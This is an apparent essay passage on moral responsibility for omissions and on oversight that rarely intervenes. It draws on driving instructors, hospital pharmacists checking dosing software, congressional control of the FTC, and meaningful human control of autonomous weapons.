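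In the case Fischer calls "Sloth", John sees a drowning child, thinks he could easily save him, can't be bothered and walks on. Unknown to John, the child is so far gone that he drowns one second after John decides. In "Shark", there is enough time, but sharks between the beach and the child would eat John. In both cases, John walks on as a result of ordinary deliberation, which could have led him to jump in if, for example, the child had been his own. He therefore controls his not jumping in, and we can blame him for not trying. But the child would have drowned whatever John did, so John lacks guidance control of the failure to save the child and is not responsible for it.

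*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a driving case that closely resembles the single second in "Sloth". Jacinta's self-driving car detects a child late and asks her to take over, leaving her fewer seconds than she needs, and the car hits the child. Even if Jacinta had ignored the request out of laziness, on Fischer's account she would be responsible for ignoring it but not for the collision.

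Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for failing to do what they could not have done, although the case of John and the sharks might suggest otherwise. In his version of "Sloth", there is plenty of time and the sea is safe. John never considers a rescue, but if he had begun to, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. He could not have saved the child, but this time he seems responsible. Fischer can agree, because the desire played no part in John's actual thinking and because the child would have lived if John had swum out.

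Alison McIntyre's example of a forest ranger sharpens the contrast. A fire is approaching from the north, and the ranger believes he could stop it by starting a backfire with petrol from his truck and matches from his kitchen. Out of laziness he does nothing, and a large area of forest burns. In the first version, the truck's tank has leaked dry and the matches are lying in a puddle. In the second, the petrol and matches are fine, but fanatical environmentalists have hired a neurologist to monitor the ranger's thoughts and block any serious idea of a backfire. The neurologist never has to intervene. The ranger cannot stop the fire in either version, but McIntyre and Fischer hold him responsible for its spread only in the second, because in the first it would have spread however hard he tried to stop it.

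Ruth's cut link is like the empty tank. She is responsible for her magazine, which came from her own decision, but not for the overdose. Her inability to prevent the overdose does not fully explain this, because the ranger with the neurologist could not have prevented the fire either.

### Three instructors who never brake

Joan, Peter and Helen each teach a one-hour driving lesson in a car with a second brake pedal. Joan watches the learner approach every junction, sees him slow down properly and keeps her foot off the brake. Peter wears sunglasses and sleeps through the lesson. Helen watches as carefully as Joan, but her pedal is disconnected and she doesn't know it. All three learners drive well, and the record for each lesson shows that the instructor never braked.

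Joan passes both stages of Fischer's test. She keeps still because she is watching and judging, and the same watching would have led her to brake if the learner had approached too fast. The car would have stopped if she had pressed the pedal. She therefore has guidance control of not braking, and of the car's passing through the junction. The learner also has guidance control of the car's passing through, because he is driving. This is compatible with Joan's control, which she exercises by letting him drive.

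Peter fails at the first stage, although his pedal works, because he is asleep and does not recognise reasons to brake. This hardly excuses him if there is an accident. Clarke notes the widely held view that responsibility for an unintentional omission must derive from some earlier action, and Peter may have chosen to teach after a night without sleep. In his later book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Omissions*, Clarke calls intentional omissions *refrainings* and the others *mere omissions*. In these terms, Joan refrains from braking at each junction, while Peter merely omits to brake.

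Helen has guidance control of her foot but not of the car, which would have gone through every junction whatever she decided. Her judgment was as good as Joan's throughout, so some philosophers would judge the two women alike. *Agency without Action* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2024) contrasts theories like Fischer's, which require knowledge and agency for accountability, with theories that focus on what an action reveals about the agent's values. Nothing is wrong with Helen's values, but the brake on her side of the car doesn't work, so she can't stop the car for the learner.

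Joan never intervened, so she has shown no exercised control. Yet if there were forty junctions, she exercised guidance control forty times. Her override count is zero, the same as Peter's. To tell them apart, we would need to know how often each of them looked at the road and made a judgment, which a brake pedal doesn't record.

At the pharmacy, when Ruth reads an order, finds the dose acceptable and lets it go, she controls its release just as Joan controls the car's passage. If Martin is on the telephone, the order goes through without any contribution from him. When he does look, whether he intervenes may depend consistently on the colour of the software's tick, but it does not depend on the dose.

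### The cost of holding the mechanism fixed

McIntyre thinks Fischer's test makes people responsible too easily. In her example, a guest at a dinner of the New York Entomological Society declines a dish of fried crickets without feeling strongly about it. To accept, she would have had to look more closely, and a closer look would have overwhelmed her with revulsion. As she actually is, she could not have eaten them in any possible situation. McIntyre finds it implausible that the guest is responsible for not eating them. She suspects Fischer of inferring that the guest could have done otherwise from the fact that she could have if the obstacle had not existed.

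Fischer replies that he never claims she could have eaten the crickets. He is examining the process that actually led her to decline, and revulsion played no part in it. This is a fair answer if the question is whether the refusal was her own doing. But suppose Joan would freeze if a lorry came straight at the car. During an hour on quiet roads, this tendency plays no role, so it does not affect the result of Fischer's test, and she keeps guidance control at every junction, even though the learner's parents would want to know that she would freeze.

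A person can have guidance control of a long uneventful run without having dispositional control. The reverse is also possible. If Peter's car had an alarm that would reliably wake him in time to brake, he would intervene successfully when needed, even though he would not be guiding the car while he slept.

A further difficulty is deciding what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer admits that he has no explicit criterion. He hopes that the unclear cases will be the ones in which we are also unsure about responsibility, so that the theory is vague where it ought to be. In supervision, though, unclear cases are common. At the end of a long day, Joan may have her eyes on the road and her mind on dinner. The theory gives no basis for choosing between describing her mechanism as "supervising a lesson", which would respond to most hazards, and as "gazing through the windscreen while planning a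 meal", which would respond to few.

Clarke argues that the process behind a person's actual movements is the wrong thing to examine. In one of his cases, he decides not to scratch his head, and a mad scientist monitoring him makes his arm flail. The scientist would end the spasm at once if Clarke intended to scratch, and Clarke knows this. The mechanism moving his arm is not his own, yet he can be responsible for not scratching. In another case, he again decides not to scratch, but steel bars around his arm, which he hasn't noticed, would have stopped him from doing so. He is plainly not responsible for not scratching, but Fischer and Ravizza's account seems to imply that he could be, because the bars are not part of the mechanism and so its test can include situations without them.

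This objection is quite damaging when applied to the driving-school car. Suppose a seat rail has trapped Joan's shoe without her noticing, so she could not have reached the pedal. The rail is not part of her thinking, so the first stage allows situations in which her foot is free. In the second stage, we imagine her foot on the pedal, and the car stops. Joan therefore counts as controlling the car's progress, while Helen, whose pedal does not work, does not. It is hard to see why control should depend on whether a fault disables the pedal or keeps the driver's foot from reaching it.

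### Whether one response is enough

Suppose an instructor notices every danger on the road but would brake only to save his own daughter. He recognises reasons in a coherent pattern and would act on them in one possible situation, so his mechanism is moderately responsive. If he sits still while the learner runs down a cyclist, he is responsible under Fischer's theory. That is surely right, since he saw the cyclist and did not care enough to move. But calling his mechanism moderately responsive greatly overstates how well he controls the car.

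A defender can say that the theory was meant for deciding whom to blame, and that blame would be very rare if it required a person to respond to every good reason. An employer who wants safe lessons could then ask for strong responsiveness instead. But strong responsiveness depends only on what the instructor would do in the most similar situation in which there is sufficient reason to brake. For Joan, this might be a learner approaching a junction slightly too fast, and an instructor who would handle that well might still freeze in front of the lorry. None of Fischer's three degrees measures what share of the dangers an overseer would catch.

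### If the operator had tried

McIntyre and Clarke prefer a simpler test: whether the person would have succeeded if she had decided to act and tried. The ranger with the neurologist would have succeeded, since his matches were dry, but the ranger with the leaking tank would not. In his 2011 paper, Clarke argues that an agent is responsible for omitting to do something only if he would have been able to do it had he intended to. He makes an exception for people who are responsible for their own inability, such as someone who released the sharks the day before. The condition gives the same result for Joan's trapped shoe and Helen's dead pedal, as it should.

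Clarke also disagrees with Fischer and Ravizza about a case in which John doesn't try to reach a child in the water. If he had tried, a bad man would have opened a gate and released sharks from a pen. Fischer and Ravizza count the opening of the gate as a triggering event. They leave it out because it never happened, and they hold John responsible. Clarke thinks John is no more responsible than if the sharks had been loose all along. The equivalent for Helen would be a finkish brake, with a connected pedal whose cable a saboteur would cut as soon as she pressed it. Under Fischer and Ravizza's rule, she would have guidance control of the car, even though the brake would fail in an emergency.

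Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, finds a fault in the rule itself. Fischer and Ravizza do not count the loose sharks' sensing of John as a triggering event, because his own jump would have caused it. But his jump would also have caused the bad man to open the gate, so the rule cannot separate the two cases as they want it to.

Peter meets Clarke's condition even though he is asleep. If he had intended to brake, he would have been able to, because he would have been awake and his pedal works. Like other accounts that begin with trying, the condition leaves out whether the agent notices the need to act. Clarke does not claim that the condition is sufficient. He also requires that the agent had the power to form the intention, which a sleeping man arguably lacks, and that nothing in the history of the agent's state of mind undermines responsibility.

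Swenson mainly objects that Clarke sets stricter conditions on responsibility for omissions than for actions. Suppose Black wants Jones to vote for candidate A and would intervene only if Jones formed an intention to vote for someone else. Jones votes for A unprompted. Those who accept Frankfurt's argument say that he is responsible for voting for A. Under Clarke's condition, he is not responsible for refraining from voting for B, because Black would have stopped him if he had intended to vote for B. Swenson finds it implausible that Jones is responsible for one and not the other when he knows that voting for A means not voting for B. Clarke answers that an omission may be merely the absence of an action and that, if so, there is no reason to expect the same requirements for both. Swenson replies that this does not explain why the difference should affect responsibility.

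Swenson draws a more radical conclusion. Loose sharks, penned sharks, a monitor who would block the thought of a rescue and Black himself all make an outcome inevitable without contributing to it, and Swenson sees no principled way to distinguish them. So either John is responsible for not saving the child even with sharks in the water, or Frankfurt's argument about Jones is in doubt. Swenson trusts his judgment that John is not responsible more than his judgment about Jones, partly because the shark case is more realistic. David Widerker's question about what Jones should have done instead also weakens Swenson's confidence about Jones.

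If Swenson is right, responsibility may require regulative control after all. In the driving-school car, a learner whose instructor would have blocked every other direction would then not be responsible for turning right, even though the instructor never touched the controls. An overseer could relieve the people she supervised of responsibility just by being alert. Some readers will take that as a reason to side with Frankfurt. Helen's case is not in dispute, since Fischer, Clarke and Swenson all say that John is not responsible for failing to save the child when the sharks are loose, and Helen is in the same position because her pedal doesn't work.

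## Power that works without being used

Joan's learner slows down before every junction. He may do this because he has learned to drive, or because he knows that Joan would otherwise brake hard and tell his parents. In the second case, her readiness to step in affects how he drives, although the record of the lesson shows only that she never braked. Political scientists and philosophers have studied this kind of power for decades, mostly between governments and their subjects.

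### Power as a change in probability

The political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Let w be Joan saying "slow down" and x the learner slowing down. If he slows at 90 per cent of junctions when she says it and at 20 per cent when she doesn't, M is 0.7. After a few lessons, he knows what she wants and slows at 90 per cent of junctions whether or not she speaks. M is then zero, although he may be following her wishes more closely than ever. The formula compares what he does when Joan speaks with what he does when she is silent, so it misses any effect she has just by sitting there. *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*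 (Samuel and Zelditch, 1986) accordingly describes Dahl's subject as power in use and Max Weber's as what one person could do to another.

In *Republican Freedom* (2008), the philosopher Philip Pettit also defines control in terms of raised probability, but he doesn't require the controller to do anything. On his account, one person controls another's choice if the choice is more likely to go the way the controller wants than it would be without the controller. For Joan, this test compares the lesson with one in which her seat is empty.

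Pettit distinguishes three forms of such control. In *interference*, the controller acts on the choice, as when Joan brakes. In *invigilation*, the controller watches, ready to interfere if the choice goes the wrong way. In *inhibition*, the other person believes someone is watching and ready to interfere, and adjusts their behavior accordingly.

Invigilation raises the probability that the car gets through a junction safely, even if the learner knows nothing about Joan's pedal. If he would handle 90 per cent of junctions safely by himself, and Joan would rescue 80 per cent of the rest, the car gets through safely 98 per cent of the time. Elsewhere Pettit calls such standby control *virtual*. His example is a herdsman who lets the cattle wander, whether or not they know he is there, and rides over only when one strays.

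Inhibition, by contrast, requires only that the learner believe the instructor is watching. Peter is asleep behind his sunglasses, but his learner thinks he is watching the road and keeps to the speed limit. As long as the learner doesn't realize Peter is asleep, Peter may restrain him as well as Joan would. But the learner can hold back only from things he knows he is doing. He can't avoid a cyclist he hasn't seen, and Peter won't brake for the cyclist either. At most, the thought of an instructor might make the learner look around more carefully.

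### Anticipated reactions

Carl Friedrich called the effect of such beliefs the *rule of anticipated reactions* and discussed it alongside influence in a chapter of *Man and His Government*. In Samuel and Zelditch's restatement, how far B complies depends on what B expects A to do rather than on what A actually does. B may have learned what to expect from dealing with A, from someone else's account, from people similar to A, or from growing up where everyone takes A's authority for granted. A new doctor may prescribe carefully because a colleague has told her about Ruth, or because the pharmacist at her last hospital was strict.

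Samuel and Zelditch also think that power grows less visible as it becomes established. The same resources produce more compliance, with fewer demands, threats and penalties. They call this an intuition that their theory is meant to explain, so it is not a finding. If they are right, a falling override rate could mean that control is growing. The political scientist Charles Merriam had made a related claim, that power is weakest when it uses violence. Friedrich thought this might go too far, because the relation between power and resistance isn't simple.

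Bachrach and Baratz's *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) comes closer to Merriam. It distinguishes power, which secures compliance by a threat, from force, which achieves its end without compliance. A sentry who shoots an intruder has used force, because the intruder did not obey him. Likewise, if Joan has to brake because the learner ignored her warning, her power over him has failed, but she still controls the car.

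According to Bachrach and Baratz, a threat gives A power over B only if B knows what A expects, regards the threatened penalty as a real loss, cares more about that loss than about what disobedience would gain, and believes that the threat is not idle. For example, a famous general may ignore the President's instructions if he calculates that the President lacks the will or the popular support to use his constitutional powers, even though those powers have not changed.

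This makes long silence risky for an overseer who relies on inhibition. The doctors in Martin's hospital may at first assume that he checks everything. If he questions nothing for a year, including a few doses they thought were high, they may conclude that he never will. Ruth's doctors have had no holds either, but if she sometimes calls to ask about an unusual dose, they have a reason to keep expecting her to act.

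The person who seems to hold power may also be the one anticipating what others will accept. Bachrach and Baratz point out that if the President submits only bills that Congress already likes, their passage does not show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, a pharmacist who challenges only the doctors who won't mind will get her way every time. Bachrach and Baratz add a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where someone grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants, then discovers that he misread that person's wishes or would not have been penalized for refusing.

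Their best-known idea is the *nondecision*. They argued that researchers who looked for power only where people were openly making decisions missed the practice of keeping decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. Whoever chooses which warnings reach the screen in a dispensary has this sort of power. If a supplier sets the software to display doses but not dangerous combinations of drugs, Ruth will never hold an order because of a combination, and the absence of such holds reflects the supplier's power rather than hers.

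In *Power* (1987), Peter Morriss warns against two mistakes, which he names after Anthony Kenny's work on abilities. The *exercise fallacy* is equating a power with its use, and the *vehicle fallacy* is equating it with whatever gives rise to it. Whisky can intoxicate even if nobody opens the bottle, and although alcohol gives it this power, the alcohol is not the power. An inspector who measures Ruth's control by counting her overrides commits the exercise fallacy, and one who concludes she has enough control because her desk has a button commits the vehicle fallacy. Bachrach and Baratz suspected that the American government made a mistake similar to the second when it armed Chiang Kai-shek during the Chinese civil war, taking the instruments of power for power itself.

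### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States Congress has many ways to control federal agencies, including hearings, budget cuts and changes to the law, but it pays little visible attention to most of what they do. Some scholars concluded that the agencies were running themselves.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that the critics were looking for the wrong kind of oversight. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two kinds they distinguished. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, all of which is costly. In *fire-alarm* oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to monitor agencies on its behalf. Legislators then respond to complaints, and McCubbins and Schwartz argue that this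 can be effective control even though intervention is rare. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* traces the argument back to Morris Ogul, who in 1976 found "latent" congressional influence where critics had seen inactivity.

Hall and Miler (2008) stress that procedures for raising complaints reduce the need for legislators to intervene, but work only if legislators still intervene occasionally. The procedures also rely on people being able to tell that something has gone wrong. A company that loses a licence will notice and complain, but a patient who bleeds after an overdose may blame the illness rather than the dose.

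In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), the economists Weingast and Moran tried to show that Congress controlled the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, even when that control was not visible. They first conceded that rare hearings prove neither control nor its absence. Congress will hold few hearings if an agency is independent, but also if the agency fears a "club behind the door" that Congress therefore seldom needs to use.

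Weingast and Moran compared the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976 with the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured these preferences by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaigning group, gives to legislators. These ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. If the FTC was following its overseers, a more liberal subcommittee should have meant a larger share of cases under new consumer laws, such as the Truth-in-Lending Act, and a smaller share under older laws, such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. Weingast and Moran found this pattern and concluded that Congress had "substantial and regular" influence without regular public hearings.

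They then used it to reinterpret the FTC's quarrel with Congress. By 1979 many people regarded the FTC as out of control, partly because it had tried to restrict television advertising to children. The Senate held hostile hearings that September, and over the next two years Congress halted the advertising rule and curbed the FTC's powers. Weingast and Moran trace the quarrel to the 1976 election. Afterwards the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. In their view, the FTC was still carrying out the wishes of the old subcommittee when the new one arrived, so it had not escaped Congress's control.

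Terry Moe (1987) rejected both the theory of congressional dominance and the evidence for it. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, an unsigned student summary of his article, he complained that the theorists assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows only that control is possible. He also thought Congress's means of punishing agencies were weaker than they looked. Cutting an agency's budget because it enforces a law too weakly leaves it even less able to enforce the law. New legislation is hard to pass, and the president, not Congress, appoints the commissioners. An agency also answers to several masters, including the White House and different factions in Congress, so it isn't clear whose preferences it would have to follow for Congress to be in control.

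Moe credits President Nixon with transforming the FTC. After a critical report by Ralph Nader's group, Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who cleared out staff hired through patronage and turned the FTC into an active consumer agency. Congress mostly went along, though some members resisted because they were losing jobs to hand out. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* gives a more mixed account, in which Nixon's appointees had help from a friendly press, an American Bar Association report, a Supreme Court decision and encouragement from Congress.

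### Changing the overseer's mind

The two sides disagree about what the FTC would have done if its overseers had wanted something else. If it was anticipating Congress, its choice of cases should change when congressional preferences change, even without a hearing, whereas if it was independent or following the president, its cases should stay the same. Weingast and Moran saw that this comparison can separate the two readings, which counting hearings cannot.

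Their data do not allow a clear comparison, however. Consumer protection was popular in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so the ratings and the cases could have risen together because the senators and the FTC were both responding to the public mood, without either following the other. Timothy Muris also criticized the estimates, and Weingast and Moran replied to him in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986).

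The turnover of 1977 would be a much better test, because the overseers changed abruptly. But the estimates end in 1976, and Weingast and Moran use them only to predict that Truth-in-Lending cases would fall drastically. They report that in the following years the FTC carried on until Congress openly punished it, which fits poorly with a theory of silent anticipation. They attribute this partly to the number of proceedings already under way, and perhaps also to the stubbornness or short-sightedness of the new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who had been chief of staff of the Senate committee that wrote much of the FTC's new legislation.

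Pertschuk's career suggests that the FTC and Congress may have been in harmony in the earlier years because they agreed. An official who agrees with his overseers behaves just like one who fears them, until the overseers change their minds. Bachrach and Baratz would say that Congress exercised no power while there was no conflict, and that the threat made no difference. After 1977 there was a conflict, and Congress had to carry out the threat. That shows the threat was real, but hardly that fear of it had made the FTC follow Congress's wishes before. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) make a similar complaint about the wider dispute in *Learning from Oversight*. Some scholars assume that expert officials will mislead legislators, others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this, and each side's conclusion follows largely from its assumption.

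A hospital could run a cleaner test by having Ruth lower the highest dose of a blood thinner she will accept for patients with poor kidneys, and tell the doctors on only half of the wards. If those doctors start prescribing lower doses before she has held any orders, and the others don't, her announcement is probably the cause. To find out whether they are afraid of a hold or persuaded by her medical reasons, the hospital would have to compare her announcement with the same advice from someone who can't hold orders.

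Even a perfect result would show only that the doctors hold back because they expect Ruth to act, not that she could stop them. Martin could make the same announcement on his own wards and get the same response, because his doctors don't know that he would miss an overdose.

The FTC may soon provide new evidence on Friedrich's rule. The American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteurs Report The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes a Supreme Court decision that struck down commissioners' protection from dismissal without cause. The commissioners now have a stronger reason to anticipate the president's wishes, even if his preferences stay the same. If their choice of cases moves towards those wishes without further dismissals, that would support the rule, although the dispute began with a dismissal, so the threat has already been carried out.

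### Masters and protectors

Pettit's interest in unused power comes from his theory of freedom, which is republican in the old philosophical sense and holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) sets out Pettit's standard example. A kindly master never interferes with her slave, but he acts only by her permission, and so she dominates him. The same holds for a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will, however unlikely he is to do so.

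A master who would never interfere still has the slave in her power, and in one sense a pharmacist who would never hold an order likewise controls the software. Simpson discusses a test by the philosopher Niko Kolodny for whether B has power over A. We imagine that B wills to interfere, hold everything else fixed as far as possible, including what other people want, and ask whether B then interferes. Suppose Martin spots the overdose and has a working button, but lets the order through to avoid the paperwork. He passes Kolodny's test, because the cabinet would have stayed locked if he had wanted it to.

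If Martin is unwilling to use his power over the order, the patient still gets ten times the proper dose. The slave objects to living at his master's discretion, and her kindness does not answer that objection because she can change her mind. The patient does not object to Martin's power over the order and would be glad if he used it. The ability to interfere at will may therefore be enough for domination, but protective supervision also requires that the supervisor would interfere when needed. It fails if the supervisor is unwilling to act, just as it does if the override button is broken.

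Pettit's account of democracy fits this distinction. The state has enormous power over its citizens, who must control it to keep it from dominating them. As Simpson reports the view, they control it through their *disposition* to resist an unresponsive government by voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution, together with the government's reluctance to provoke them. A people strong enough to resist but willing to put up with anything would not meet this condition, so Pettit too requires readiness as well as strength where unused control has to protect someone.

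Critics think Pettit makes too much of powers that nobody is likely to use. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagines a former Soviet general who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in Ukraine during the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby. Pettit's theory seems to imply that people all over the world became freer when the general gave up the missiles, although they had never heard of him. Gaus accepts that these people had been less secure than they thought, but finds it absurd to say they had been less free. Goldwater explains that some rival theorists think unfreedom depends on how probable interference is. Moen describes a "pure negative" view, on which another person's mere power to interfere does not make anyone unfree.

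Pettit replies that when someone already has an unchecked power to interfere, the mere possibility of its use counts against freedom, but when someone might only acquire such a power, it counts only if they are likely enough to acquire it. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts that the general therefore threatens people's freedom, because he has the missiles and only his own inclinations restrain him. The paper treats the case as a sign that institutions have failed to monitor dangerous weapons, not as a reason to abandon the theory.

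Simpson takes the objection further. He argues that a few neighbours could combine to attack someone whom none of them could overpower alone. If their decency doesn't count as protection, everyone who lives among other people is dominated. Lovett and Pettit dispute his argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. One possible answer is that the neighbours have no joint power until they organise, so only the likelihood of their organising should matter.

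The republican reply is reasonable in the general's case, because his victims would have no remedy if his mood changed. But it doesn't support relying on a rarely used override. If there is one chance in a hundred that Martin would press the button when a patient needed it, his ability to press it does little to protect the patient.

But the critics' emphasis on probability can also mislead an employer. Suppose the software releases a dangerous order once in ten years, and that Ruth would hold 95 per cent of such orders and Martin 1 per cent. In any month, the chance of an override is below 1 per cent for both of them, so by that measure both have a power they are very unlikely to use. The patient's safety depends on the probability of an override *when one is needed*, which is 95 times as high for Ruth as for Martin.

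### Whether a machine can anticipate an overseer

The learner and the commissioners can anticipate a reaction and change their behaviour to avoid it, but software that follows fixed rules cannot. It checks each order the same way whether Ruth, Martin or nobody is at the desk.

People around the software can anticipate Ruth's reactions on its behalf. The developers who built in her limits may have agreed with her, or may have wanted to avoid a product she would keep stopping. In the second case, Friedrich's rule applies to the developers, and her influence reaches the software only when they update it. If she later becomes stricter, or a new pharmacist replaces her, the software keeps applying the old limits until somebody changes them.

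A supplier could instead train the software on past corrections. Given five years of orders that pharmacists held, it might learn to block similar ones before they reached the screen. This partly resembles how Samuel and Zelditch think people form expectations, through direct experience or by generalising from similar cases. But the training data would leave out corrections that pharmacists should have made and didn't. If the supplier counts every released order as correct, an overdose that everyone missed becomes an example of an acceptable dose. Martin's clean log would be very poor training data, because it would contain no examples of anything being wrong.

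As the software gets better at matching Ruth's past judgments, she holds fewer orders, so the supplier has less new evidence to train the software on what she would reject now. She could change her mind about a drug without the change appearing in the log, particularly if the software rarely releases an order that would reveal it.

The test of a changed overseer also applies here. If Ruth adopts a lower limit, fixed software will carry on as before, and trained software will generally do so until the supplier gives it new examples. A program that reads her current limits from a table will change at once, but it is then following her instruction, and we can explain the change without an expectation about her reaction.

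If neither the software nor the people who maintain it adjust to the overseer, the only standby control left is invigilation. Peter's sunglasses may restrain a nervous learner, but they would have no effect on a self-driving car, so he would have to stay awake.

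## Tracking and tracing when the operator never intervenes

Joan and Ruth each supervise a machine alone. Most automated systems also depend on designers, managers and regulators, who shape what the system does but have no stop button at hand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* when the whole arrangement of people and machines is under human control.

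Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep *meaningful human control* over such weapons. But nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant, so engineers did not know what to build and lawmakers did not know what to require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*, and neither requires anyone to override the system.

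### From one person to a system

Both conditions come from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, in which a person has guidance control of an action when it results from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. They mainly had in mind processes inside one person's head. Some philosophers think the mind extends beyond the brain, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an autonomous system can likewise be part of the mechanism through which people act. When a commander sends an armed drone, the mechanism includes the commander, her staff, the drone's sensors and software, and the screens that connect them.

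The tracking condition requires this larger mechanism to respond to reasons, and the tracing condition requires some human to own it. A system that fails the tracking condition is like a man with a severe phobia, whose mind causes his behaviour although his reasons do not guide it. One that fails the tracing condition is like someone who has been brainwashed and acts on another person's reasons.

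### The tracking condition

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the relevant facts. To say what "responds" means, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. According to Nozick, a person knows that something is true if:

1. it is true,
2. she believes it,
3. she would not believe it if it were false, and
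4. she would believe it if it were true.

Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and you go to make coffee just before Federer serves for the match. While you are away, rain stops play and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer win the recorded match and turn off the television. Play then resumes and Federer wins. Your belief that he won this year is true and you had good grounds for it, but you do not know that he won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

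A weapon has to track in two ways. It must correctly detect whether there are children at the target, and it must change what it does when the commander's moral reasons change. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, they might be a legitimate target, so the commander could have reason to change the plan, and the weapon would have to follow the new one.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the first kind of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified every new picture correctly, but it relied on the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To track wolves, the program would have to recognise them against many different backgrounds and reject huskies against the same backgrounds.

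Anyone supervising this program would have had nothing to correct, so its override rate would have been zero. Its correct answers all came from pictures in which snow and wolves went together. This is why it matters that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. A system that happens to respond to the right things does not meet their condition unless someone can show that it responds to them. They leave open how reliable the response must be and expect the threshold to vary with the system's purpose. For instance, a robot that works with patients should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop.

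### The tracing condition

A drunk driver who causes an accident may be incapable of acting responsibly at the time. We still blame him, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers say that his responsibility *traces* back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility for the accident would trace back to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with several people and a machine. Modern airliners carry an automatic collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to it, but he can override it, for example when the other plane's pilot has obviously overridden his own. In earlier work, van den Hoven argued that before a pilot starts work, he must check that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone else check. If he could have checked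 but did not, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to his failure to check.

The pilot must also rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If he did everything he should and the system still left him helpless, responsibility may trace to one of them. Designers therefore also have a duty to build the system so that its users can make such checks without undue difficulty.

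The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that the commanders will take the moral decisions, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Even if all of them are honest and competent, the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one person meets both requirements.

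### Why nobody needs to override the system

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures when they plan an operation, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think Roorda is too confident in present procedures, because commanders may not understand the weapons well enough. But they agree with him that someone can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time.

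Under the tracking and tracing account, a system that nobody has ever overridden, or that nobody could override, can be under meaningful human control. Tracking is a property of the whole system, which must track human reasons, but not any particular person's. A system may ignore the operator's reasons on some occasions and still track those of designers, commanders or legislators. Tracing needs only one suitable person, who may be any of these people. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets the account in the same way, holding that there is meaningful human control as long as the two conditions apply to some of the many people involved.

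Control may improve without any change to the machine or its operator. If a driverless car cannot deal safely with cyclists, the authorities can build it a separate lane, so that it meets fewer situations in which it would fail to respond to the right reasons.

A system can be under control in this sense and still be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons as she intends, and she understands it perfectly. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control and that she is plainly to blame for the attack.

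### Why a person with a button is not enough

An operator can have a button and still lack the information or attention to use it well, as in the example of Martin's desk at the hospital. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the operator may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more morally.

A system can therefore be beyond meaningful control even if its operator is excellent. Suppose Ruth can stop any overdose she sees, but the software sends a tenth of the orders straight to the wards without showing them to her. Her judgment and her stop button have no effect on those orders.

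### Whose reasons the system should track

A driver who turns right may intend to leave the motorway, get home, and be well rested for work tomorrow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a *proximity scale*. *Proximal* reasons, such as the intention to steer right now, are simple and usually close in time to what the car does. *Distal* reasons, such as a plan to get home safely, are more complex and further removed. Laws and social norms are more distal still and typically belong to governments and societies rather than drivers.

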